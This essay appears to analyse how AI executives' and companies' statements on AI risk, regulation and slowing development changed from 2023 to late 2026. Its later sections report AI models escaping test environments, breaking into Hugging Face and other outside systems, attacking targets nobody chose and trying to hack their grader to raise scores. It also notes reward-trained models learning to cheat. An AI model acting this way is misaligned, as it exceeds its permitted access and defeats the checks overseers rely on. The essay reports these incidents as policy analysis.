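Rivals can't disable a project they don't know about. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that frontier AI needs enormous data centres, which are visible from satellites, and that spying on most AI companies would take only an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging service Slack. But satellite images don't show whether the chips in a data centre are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. Spies who could find out would also have to report quickly, because if AI were speeding up research tenfold, a month-old report would miss what would ordinarily be ten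 months of progress.

They suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules, without revealing its secrets. This could work, though they admit it is speculative. It would also provide much of the verification they say a moratorium lacks, and the remaining difference between MAIM and a moratorium would be MAIM's threat of force.

Attacking a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. To reduce that risk, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Schmidt co-wrote, advises countries to agree in advance on what each stage of escalation means, to improve their cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, and to build data centres far from cities. Schmidt and his co-authors deny that they are recommending attacks, just as people who analysed nuclear deterrence weren't recommending nuclear war.

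*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out a weakness in the preference for cyberattacks. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of ballistic missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to accept that projects must stay vulnerable, since they recommend protecting AI companies against well-financed terrorists but not against the most capable governments. That would be hard to accept for a company whose models are its main asset, and for a government that thinks it is ahead.

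Mistakes could also lead to war. MAIM works better with more watchers, because one alarmed rival is enough to stop a project, but more watchers also make false alarms more likely. If each of three rivals had a 5% chance each year of mistaking an ordinary data centre for a dangerous one, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 14% a year.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues sensibly avoid the term AGI and watch for particular abilities, above all fully autonomous AI research. But companies may hand over research to AI gradually. If AI does 80% of the work this year and 90% next year, no single step is an obvious reason to attack, and each government has an incentive to stay just below whatever its rivals will tolerate. The nuclear comparison is weakest here, because a missile launch is a definite event. Hendrycks and colleagues candidly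 list defining thresholds among the "wicked problems", which have no final solution and need continual attention. But this means the deterrent they describe as already in place lacks an essential part.

### Schmidt in 2026

Some of Schmidt's statements that appear to date from 2026 are older. Dnevnik.ba's *Bivši šef Google* (2026), a Bosnian report from September, says he advised people to unplug AI, but the thousand-step recipes and cooperating agents it describes match those in his interview with Gardels more than two years earlier.

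His new remarks were often about economics. In July he joined more than 200 economists and technology leaders, including 16 Nobel laureates, in warning that AI could reshape the economy (Sunil, 2026, *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI*). In October he said AI could eliminate thousands of jobs held by "glue people", who coordinate others (Fore, 2026, *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*). The same month he told Norway's sovereign wealth fund that people were watching the birth of a non-human intelligence and that the AI boom was not a bubble (reported by the Ukrainian site InternetUA). He also complained that the industry does "a terrible job of marketing our benefits" (TechRadar, *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem*).

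Schmidt no longer saw AI self-improvement as a distant prospect. In a talk reported by The Sociable, he said that people in San Francisco expected it within two years and that he would double that to four. In March 2026 he still described it as something for the next few years, according to The Singju Post (2026). At the end of November he was saying "It is Happening Now", at least according to the headline of Mark (2026), *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt*.

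If the headline is accurate, then by the test he gave ABC, it is time to think seriously about unplugging. He may have meant only that AI is helping people do research faster, which his paper distinguishes from a full recursion. But if a co-author of that paper can describe the present state of AI so loosely, a foreign intelligence service could easily misjudge it too.

Wang, now chief AI officer at Meta, one of the companies trying to build superintelligence, was more direct. On November 22 he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", and he criticized people in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable (Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

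### Two meanings of "manageable"

Gates thinks a risk is manageable if people can adapt to it. In his view, courts, teachers, software companies and voters can each deal with part of the problem and correct their mistakes as they go, so nobody needs to stop AI development. Schmidt thinks the worst risks are manageable only if some governments can stop others from taking them. He also sees a role for ordinary rules, but doesn't expect them to restrain a country that thinks it could win an AI race.

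Their views are closest on terrorism. Hendrycks and colleagues don't rely on deterrence against terrorist groups, which have no data centres to threaten. They want governments to track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, and companies to withhold the weights of any model that could help make weapons of mass destruction. These measures would address the danger Gates put first in 2026 better than anything in his 2023 essay, because a society can't adapt to an engineered pandemic in the time it takes to spread. They would also restrict the open models Huang promotes.

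Neither man explains what to do if a company loses control of a system that no rival government thought worth attacking. Gates hasn't made this scenario a priority. Schmidt's deterrent is supposed to prevent it, but that works only if somebody notices the danger in time.

### Whether leaving office made them franker

Schmidt does seem franker since leaving Alphabet. In 2016, while he was its executive chairman, he made light of fears about AI by asking whether people wouldn't simply notice the problem and start turning off the computers. By 2024 he was warning that people might have to turn them off. After leaving the company, he also said in GZERO Media's *We have to control AI before it controls us* that the pursuit of advertising and engagement can conflict with democratic values. That would be awkward for a serving Google executive to say, and it would be harder still for one to discuss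 when China might reasonably sabotage an American data centre. But he may have changed his mind because AI improved enormously between 2016 and 2024.

Gates doesn't fit the pattern. In January 2015, while still on Microsoft's board, he wrote that he was worried about superintelligence and didn't understand why some people weren't. In 2023, three years after leaving the board, he set superintelligence aside and wrote about deepfakes and homework. Hassabis and Suleyman have also spoken about AI's risks while in office.

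Both men also kept ties to the business. Gates continued to advise Microsoft after leaving its board, and had worked with OpenAI since 2016. Schmidt invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. When he told the Norwegian fund that AI was not a bubble, he cited Anthropic's revenue, which he said was growing twice as fast as Google's ever had.

Schmidt's other interests are closer to his theory of deterrence. He led a US government commission on AI and national security, then founded a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project. He has also built up a company that makes military drones, and *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that Western countries make more drones. He would probably believe in deterrence even without the drone company, since he has spent years advising governments on defence. But someone with that background may be inclined to see AI as a contest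 between armed states and slow to consider an agreement that doesn't depend on threats.

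## How company statements changed from 2023 to mid-2026

Gates and Schmidt now speak mostly for themselves, but serving executives also speak through their companies' testimony, regulatory filings and signed commitments, which changed a great deal between 2023 and 2025. In September 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, told senators that Congress should require developers of the most powerful AI models to get a licence. In May 2025 he told senators how America could win the AI race but left out licensing.

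### Pauses, licences and promises

In March 2023 Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. Pichai wouldn't commit Google to a pause without governments, but the signatories had already asked governments to impose one if the labs couldn't quickly arrange it themselves.

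Pichai didn't support a moratorium either, though he did want rules. Mollman (2023), in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*, quotes him saying that AI was "too important an area not to regulate" and "too important an area not to regulate well". When the interviewers asked whether AI could destroy humanity, he said this was within the "spectrum of possibilities".

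Microsoft was much more specific. In May 2023, Smith proposed in *Governing AI* that a new government agency should license the most capable models and the data centres that run them. Developers would have to notify the agency of large training runs, check models for dangerous abilities, and have outside experts test them before release. Smith also wanted "safety brakes" that could shut down AI controlling electricity grids, water or traffic, and compared them to the lift brake that Elisha Otis demonstrated in 1854. He wrote that society shouldn't leave such matters to "good judgment and self-restraint alone".

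Smith also considered the objection that a system more capable than people might work around its brake. He answered that outside testers had found GPT-4 and Claude unable to evade human oversight. That finding covered only the models of 2023, and he accepted that testing would have to continue.

Google was less keen on new regulators. Walker, its president of global affairs, set out three goals, opportunity, responsibility and security, in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* (2023). Google didn't want to advance any of them at the expense of the others, according to Business Standard's *Getting AI right requires policy framework ensuring accountability* (2023). In July, Google told the White House that it opposed a single "super regulator" for AI and asked for a national council on AI security and competitiveness, MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind had also lobbied the European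 Union in 2022 and 2023 not to classify general-purpose AI as "high-risk", a classification that would have brought stricter duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025).

The same month, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and four other developers made voluntary commitments to the White House. One of the four was Inflection, which Suleyman then ran. Nvidia joined in September. The companies promised to have people attack their models before release to find weaknesses, share information about dangers, protect their systems against theft, and help the public recognize AI-generated images and audio.

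None of this required anyone to slow down, and some of it required little change. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scores companies on their public record, gives Google credit for advancing safety research because it regularly publishes and funds such work, as it had already done for years.

The companies promised more at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen developers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. A company might therefore have to stop work on an unfinished model. But each company would set its own thresholds, in a framework it was to publish by February 2025.

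### Brad Smith before the Senate

Smith wrote two pieces of testimony for the same legislature, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* in 2023 and *Winning the AI race* 20 months later, in 2025.

| Subject | September 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | "Congress should prioritize AI safety and security" | The word doesn't appear |
| China | No mention | More than a dozen mentions; America must "outcompete nations like China" |
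| Energy | AI that controls the power grid needs "safety brakes" | America must "modernize our electric grid" to supply AI |
| Speed | Senators are showing the "urgency and speed" that regulation needs | The race for foreign markets will probably go to "the fastest first mover" |

Smith used the word "safety" about 30 times in 2023. He used "race" that year only to mean a mortgage applicant's race, in a passage about discrimination, and not to mean competition. In 2023 he wanted to protect the power grid from AI, but by 2025 he wanted to expand it to supply AI with electricity.

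Some of the contrast comes from the hearings' different subjects. In 2023 Smith was commenting on a plan by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley to regulate AI. The 2025 hearing was about winning the AI race, so he was expected to address that. But he also discussed a national shortage of electricians and a trial of AI at the Texas transport department, so he could have mentioned safety brakes too.

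Smith still supported some oversight. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the witnesses whether the country needed the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to support the development of AI standards. Smith said yes. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had called for licensing in 2023, replied, "I don't think we need it" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senator Cantwell Q&A*, 2025). Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) describes the hearing as a notable shift for some of the industry's leaders, who urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach.

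Smith's interest in spreading AI quickly wasn't new either. In 2023, in a digression from the case for regulation, he had pointed out that a German invented Europe's printing press but the Dutch and English made the most of it. In 2025 he made the same argument with electricity as the example, and it took up much of his testimony.

### Google's advice to the White House

Google answered requests from the White House's science and technology office in July 2023 and March 2025. In the later submission, *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), it complained that "AI policymaking has paid disproportionate attention to the risks". Its first detailed recommendation was about electricity, because it considered a shortage of new energy supply "the core constraint" on building AI infrastructure in the near term.

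Google also advised that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on AI model development. Smith's 2023 licensing plan would have consisted largely of such checkpoints. Google also wanted developers to bear no responsibility for their customers' misuse of models. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* gives the example of someone using a future Gemini to create a new pathogen.

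Google still wanted federal experts to be able to test frontier models, through voluntary evaluations, for abilities related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also cited progress towards AGI as a reason for new government work on national security. It didn't mention the possibility of people losing control of an AI system. The risks it did mention were mostly ones that an enemy or a criminal might exploit, which are easier to discuss with an administration concerned about national strength.

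Microsoft's submission is harder to compare because the company had not published the full text when Meyer (2025) compared the companies' proposals in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) describes a summary in which Microsoft asked for infrastructure, training, access to data, faster permits, support for NIST and stronger protection against AI fraud.

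### The weapons pledge

On February 4, 2025, Google updated its AI principles, removing its promises not to use AI in weapons designed to hurt people or for surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Pichai had made both promises in 2018, after employees protested against the company's work on a Pentagon project to improve how weapons systems identify targets.

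Hassabis and Manyika explained the new principles in a blog post. "There's a global competition taking place for AI leadership," they wrote, and they thought democracies should lead. Both men have taken existential risk seriously in public, so they could have thought that military AI was dangerous and that democracies shouldn't leave it to others. Google's abstention hadn't stopped other American companies from working for the Pentagon.

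Here Google gave up a limit on its own conduct, whereas leaving a topic out of a speech commits a company to nothing. The limit had lasted less than seven years, and no outsider could make Google keep it. Outsiders cannot enforce the Seoul commitments either.

### Chips and state laws

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, partly to stop them from reaching China through third countries. The companies all objected to this "diffusion rule", but their objections reflected their different businesses. Google said it placed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers. Microsoft wanted to keep the security standards for data centres but remove the caps on the number of chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, criticised the whole rule, and Huang later called export controls on China a failure. The Trump administration dropped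 the rule in May 2025.

In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon and Microsoft supported a bill to give American customers priority over buyers in China for advanced chips. Nvidia opposed it. Amazon and Microsoft buy enormous numbers of these chips, so the bill would have helped them get more. All three companies talked about beating China, but they disagreed about what that required, in line with their financial interests.

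The companies were more united on state laws. Google asked the federal government to override state rules for frontier models. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, Huang said separate rules in each state would halt the industry and that he preferred a federal law.

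A ban on state AI laws without a federal law to replace them would mostly have meant less regulation. There are good reasons to prefer a single federal law to fifty state laws, and someone who wanted strict regulation might agree.

### Studies of corporate language

A few studies have looked for such changes more systematically. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) examined 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. He coded their sentences for excessive trust in technology as a solution to social problems, and for statements against such trust. Each text's main score is the difference between the two. A second score gives the smaller as a percentage of the larger, which shows how mixed the text's position is.

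Pérez-Urbina found a wide range of views, with more polarization and a general increase in this kind of trust after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Executives often acknowledged a risk only as a "strategic preamble" to proposing more technology. Nvidia's sale of a product to contain AI agents fits this pattern, though an engineer who sincerely wanted to reduce a risk might write the same way. Fourteen texts over about eight years are too few to date the change precisely, and Pérez-Urbina treats the scores only as a guide to closer reading.

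*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) counts keywords in OpenAI's public writing from 2015 to 2025. The use of safety and risk terms in the company's web articles rose sharply after 2022 and peaked in 2024. The timing fits the change at Microsoft, but a keyword count can't distinguish a warning about extinction from an announcement about safety settings for children.

Companies' annual reports to American investors mentioned AI risks more often, but these were mainly legal and competitive risks. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) reports that the share of firms mentioning AI risks grew sevenfold between 2022 and 2024, to more than 43%. For the top technology firms, the risks included falling behind in AI, so a company that reported more risk could mean that it needed to move faster.

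These executives have been more open about AI risk than many large companies. *Unmitigated?* (2026) estimates that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest companies, and 32% of the largest 100, have acknowledged no AI risks in public. Apart from weapons and cyberattacks, companies rarely mentioned the risks with the most severe consequences, so even Jassy's brief remark about extinction was unusual.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

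The names of the international AI summits changed along with the companies' statements. Britain held a "Safety" summit in 2023, France an "Action" summit in 2025, and India an "Impact" summit in February 2026. Google DeepMind said in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* that it wanted more developers to make safety commitments as their systems approached the frontier, and more practices to become standard.

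In New Delhi, Pichai devoted the part of his speech about responsibility to internet cables, job training, and a tool that helps people check whether content is authentic. A listener could have concluded that the main danger of AI was that some people would have too little access to it, although an opening speech isn't directly comparable to a written policy response.

Two months later Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at hacking. It gave access to selected organizations, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, so that they could repair their software. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had lobbied against state regulation of AI in 2025, and Nvidia's chief executive had criticized it too. All four companies took part in a scheme that relied on a developer restricting its own model. This caution was easy for them to support because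 they got the model early and their own products became safer.

### Why the statements changed

The change of administration explains much of the shift in company statements. Donald Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. His officials then asked companies how to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the companies' answers focused on that goal. Google wrote that the excessive attention to risk was "beginning to shift under the new Administration". Smith praised several of Trump's executive orders in his testimony.

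But the turn had begun by November 2023, when Walker (2023), in *An opportunity agenda for AI*, wrote that it was "time to widen the aperture" of governments' work on AI. Biden had signed his order two weeks before. Google's lobbying in Europe began earlier still. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* accuses the industry of making "fickle" policy promises after presenting itself as pro-regulation in 2023. The charge fits OpenAI and Microsoft, but Google had resisted strict rules all along. Nvidia changed even less. In September 2023 its chief scientist, William Dally, testified at the same hearing as Smith that uncontrollable AGI was science fiction.

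Competition from China is harder to separate from the change of president, because the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of Trump's inauguration. R1 came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model at a much lower price, and within a week Nvidia had lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day. Executives now had good reason to think that America's lead was smaller than they had supposed, which gave them better evidence for an argument the industry already used. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that Mark Zuckerberg had prepared to tell senators in 2018 that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

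Commercial pressure could account for Microsoft's position in both years. In 2023 it could easily have afforded licences that might have deterred smaller rivals, and it would have run many of the licensed data centres. By 2025 it was spending more than $80 billion a year on infrastructure, and it needed Washington's help to get permits, electricity and customers abroad. This doesn't prove that Smith was insincere either time. A company can believe in a policy that also suits it, and may stop promoting it when it becomes expensive.

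The explanation most favourable to the companies is that they learned from experience. Developers trained many models more powerful than GPT-4 and civilization survived, which should have made people a little less worried. Suppose someone in 2023 considered two theories equally likely, one in which AI had a 20% chance of causing an obvious disaster within two years and one in which it had a 1% chance. After two years without a disaster, the probability of the first theory should fall from 50% to about 45%.

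Google's submission and Smith's testimony didn't offer the better evidence that a larger change of mind would need. In 2023 Smith had even warned that although relatively few AI systems yet needed safety brakes, "we shouldn’t use that as an excuse for delay". He wanted the rules ready before the dangerous systems arrived, so he should have expected the two quiet years that followed.

### Emphasis and belief

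The executives don't seem to have become less worried about the danger. When Fridman asked about it directly, three months after Google complained that risk was getting too much attention, Pichai's answer wasn't reassuring, and neither was Suleyman's essay of November 2025. Microsoft also kept publishing the annual report on responsible AI that it had promised in 2023. In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the company says that linking AI tools together for complex tasks "expands the risk landscape".

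Executives at Google and Microsoft probably changed their emphasis much more than their beliefs. Huang, by contrast, became more dismissive when people asked him directly about extinction.

A change of emphasis can still do harm. Lawmakers decide what to regulate partly from testimony and official submissions, and few of them will have listened to a long podcast to hear Pichai's views on extinction. His own argument depends on people seeing the danger and acting in time, and Google makes that less likely when it leaves loss of control out of its advice to the White House.

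## The calls to slow down in autumn 2026

Google left loss of control out of its advice to the White House in 2025, but by the summer of 2026 AI companies were reporting small cases of it. In July, OpenAI's most advanced model broke out of its test environment and into Hugging Face to score higher on an internal test, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also got into outside systems during tests. The next few months tested Pichai's argument that people will pull together as a danger like this grows.

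### The summer of 2026

Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists the rival plans that industry leaders published that July. On July 14 Hassabis proposed a standards body, paid for by the industry and overseen by the federal government, that would test models before release. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but might become binding. Ten days later Huang argued that open models help people defend against cyberattacks, and got Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open models. On July 27 Amodei called for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips.

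Google's support for testing is consistent with its support for open models, but this position relies heavily on the tests, because no company can recall an open model after people have downloaded it.

The same month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", because those tools didn't exist and each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

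In August OpenAI unilaterally delayed the release of its Astra model after finding that the model might pose critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Four weeks after that statement, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down.

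### Amodei's essay

On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must increase models' capabilities more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was his alarm at the break-in at Hugging Face, where a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them.

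Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. But Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
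2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some kinds of agreement between competitors raise legal problems.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and work out how to verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Without the evaluators, no company could trust another's promise to slow down, although having them wouldn't by itself slow anyone down.

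He also explained why he hadn't supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time could do little to deceive people or act on their own, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026, he wrote, researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had. This is a good reason to value extra time more now, but it also means that extra time becomes useful only when the danger is already close, which leaves little time for slow negotiations.

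Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But he also wrote that if democracies slowed down by more than their companies' lead over authoritarian governments, chiefly China's, Chinese projects would overtake them. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind. If the lead were eight months, American companies could slow down by eight months at most, which is less than he wanted.

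The lead might be easier to keep than this suggests. Chinese developers rely partly on distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, so if the leading American models improved more slowly, Chinese models probably would too. Amodei also wants controls on distillation and chips, which could lengthen the lead. Without a long enough lead, a slowdown of the length he wants would need China's agreement, and American companies have less influence over his third step than over the others.

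### What the other leaders endorsed

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three rivals supported Amodei within nine hours of the essay's publication. Musk wrote "Dario is right" after about an hour. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis said that evening that the essay "points towards the right path forward". Berkowitz writes that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down, though Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause.

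Hassabis already preferred a slower pace before the summer's incidents. At Davos in January 2026 he said that "maybe it would be good to have a slightly slower pace", and Amodei agreed, as Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reported. The incidents may have made it easier for Hassabis to support a particular plan.

His support also didn't commit Google to anything. He had stopped running Google DeepMind five weeks earlier, so Kavukcuoglu and Pichai would now decide whether to slow Gemini's development. In May Pichai had said that responsible labs approaching recursive self-improvement would consult people outside their companies. According to Amodei, the industry had reached the beginning of that stage over the summer. Pichai's commitment that autumn was to sign the White House accord, which requires outside checks but no slowdown.

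Nadella responded on September 13. He backed deliberate pacing and wanted more than a few companies to have a say in governing AI, according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*. He also supported embedded evaluators, as Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026) reported.

The next evening Nadella sent Microsoft's staff a memo, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *微软CEO纳德拉发布警告：AI必须处于人类控制之下* (2026). He told them to take as much time as they need as the risks rise, because a company that doesn't will lose society's permission to operate anyway. His three priorities were to keep AI under human control and broadly beneficial to society, to let customers keep control of their own knowledge, and to ensure that people living near Microsoft's data centres benefit from them. The same day, Suleyman published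 Microsoft's draft code of conduct and wrote that things his team had long worried about in theory had become very real. He also called for the top labs to coordinate.

Amazon's spokesperson didn't call for a slowdown, and Jassy's ranking of cybersecurity above extinction in October suggests that he didn't share Amodei's priorities.

These leaders endorsed different things. Amodei wanted to limit how fast capabilities grow. In his memo, Nadella compared pacing to research and testing before a product launch. Altman accepted outside monitoring and, according to IT之家, supported slowing deployment where safety required it. Slowing deployment would not necessarily slow the growth of capabilities, because a company can delay releasing one model while training its successor as fast as ever.

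Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the agreement a rare moment but pointed out that other forces were still pushing to go faster. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump who was among those pushing, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. The dare was partly unfair, since a company that slows down alone may lose its influence to a less careful one. But Anthropic could publish its own limit on speed, even a conditional one, and let others match it.

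### Trump's answer

Trump didn't accept that there was an emergency. The Associated Press reported his "hoax" remark on September 14, two days after Amodei's essay, and he used the same word in his call to Huang that month. Anyone who expects visible danger to unite people has to explain why that summer's incidents didn't convince the president.

But on September 29 Trump hosted a lunch for technology executives and signed an AI safety accord with six companies. He hadn't become much keener on regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding". The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

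Trump's tone continued to vary. In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The two remarks are compatible if by "guardrails" he mainly meant companies' voluntary measures.

### The White House Accord

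Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the accord and circulated a draft before the lunch, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea came out of his conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, and Huang helped gather support. The executives who signed were Zuckerberg, Huang, Pichai, Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

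The White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks developers of frontier models to establish four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarizes:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training as well as after release.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
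3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies should also make sure that their models don't hack other systems or get into them in unintended ways. This was clearly a response to the summer's incidents. The first layer covers training, which a promise about releases would miss. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

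But the accord creates no legal duties or penalties, and it originally had no deadlines. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On December 3 it met with the six companies and agreed on the first deadlines. Each company is to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also set a January date for board reviews (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They still face no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

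An auditor of this kind may learn much less than the embedded evaluators Amodei wanted. A company could satisfy the accord by hiring a firm that visits twice a year and reads documents the company has selected. An evaluator with an employee's access could discover problems missing from those documents. The standards due in January could close this gap, but the six companies that have to meet them are also writing them.

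Nadella and Bezos attended the lunch, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the accord. The accord and its deadlines, which apply only weakly to the signatories, don't apply to either company.

| Company | Response to the call for a slower pace | Signed the accord? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Hassabis supported its direction | Yes, through Pichai |
| Microsoft | Nadella supported deliberate pacing and outside evaluators | No |
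| Amazon | A spokesperson called for testing, but not for a slowdown | No |
| Nvidia | Huang said development should go as fast as it safely can | Yes, through Huang |

Whether a company signed the accord had little to do with whether it wanted to slow down. Microsoft supported pacing but didn't sign, while Nvidia's chief executive called the predictions of extinction nonsense and helped promote the accord. Nadella had asked for outside testing two weeks before the lunch, so the accord required little that he hadn't already recommended. Microsoft and Amazon might have thought it was meant for companies closer to the frontier, though Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed it.

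Microsoft's and Amazon's absence from the accord matters less than it might, because they mostly sell other companies' most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, so outside auditors should check the controls on GPT and Claude. But the accord doesn't cover Microsoft's MAI models or Amazon's Nova, and Microsoft intends to build frontier models. Microsoft could still follow the four layers voluntarily, which would be legally no weaker than the signatories' promises.

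### A limit on capability

The accord does not limit how capable a model may become. Amodei returned to this in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei still considered a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

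On November 30 Altman and Brockman proposed their own limits, The Next Web reported. Labs would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and could pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. The limits would change over time. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

A limit needs a measure, and Pachocki suggested perplexity. A language model reads a text and gives a probability to each word that might come next. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* words that actually came next, then:

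perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as though it were guessing among ten equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and changes smoothly as models improve, and a limit on it would apply to a model before anyone knew which dangerous skills it had.

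Kaplan replied for Anthropic four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text, so of two models with the same perplexity, one could be far more dangerous than the other. A lab that had reached the limit could keep improving its model this way. That might even increase the danger, because a model trained to earn rewards can learn to cheat to get them, and the agents at Hugging Face were trying to improve their score.

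Better measures may exist, and labs could combine several. But Pachocki and Kaplan had both signed the July statement saying that the world lacked the tools to pace AI, and in December their companies still hadn't agreed on what to measure. Even if every leader had sincerely wanted to slow down in September, they couldn't have written a limit and checked each other's compliance with it.

### Whether danger brought coordination

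Amodei's three steps are a convenient standard for judging how much the companies and governments had achieved by early December:

| Step | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic had begun working with them, and six companies had promised to hire auditors |
| Agreement among democracies | Six American companies had agreed on kinds of control, but not on a limit to speed or ability |
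| Agreement with China | The White House had taken steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents |

Congress had passed no law to regulate frontier AI. Its members had put forward three major proposals, according to a December article in Transformer. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers elsewhere were also stuck on how to balance safety and innovation when Amodei published his first essay.

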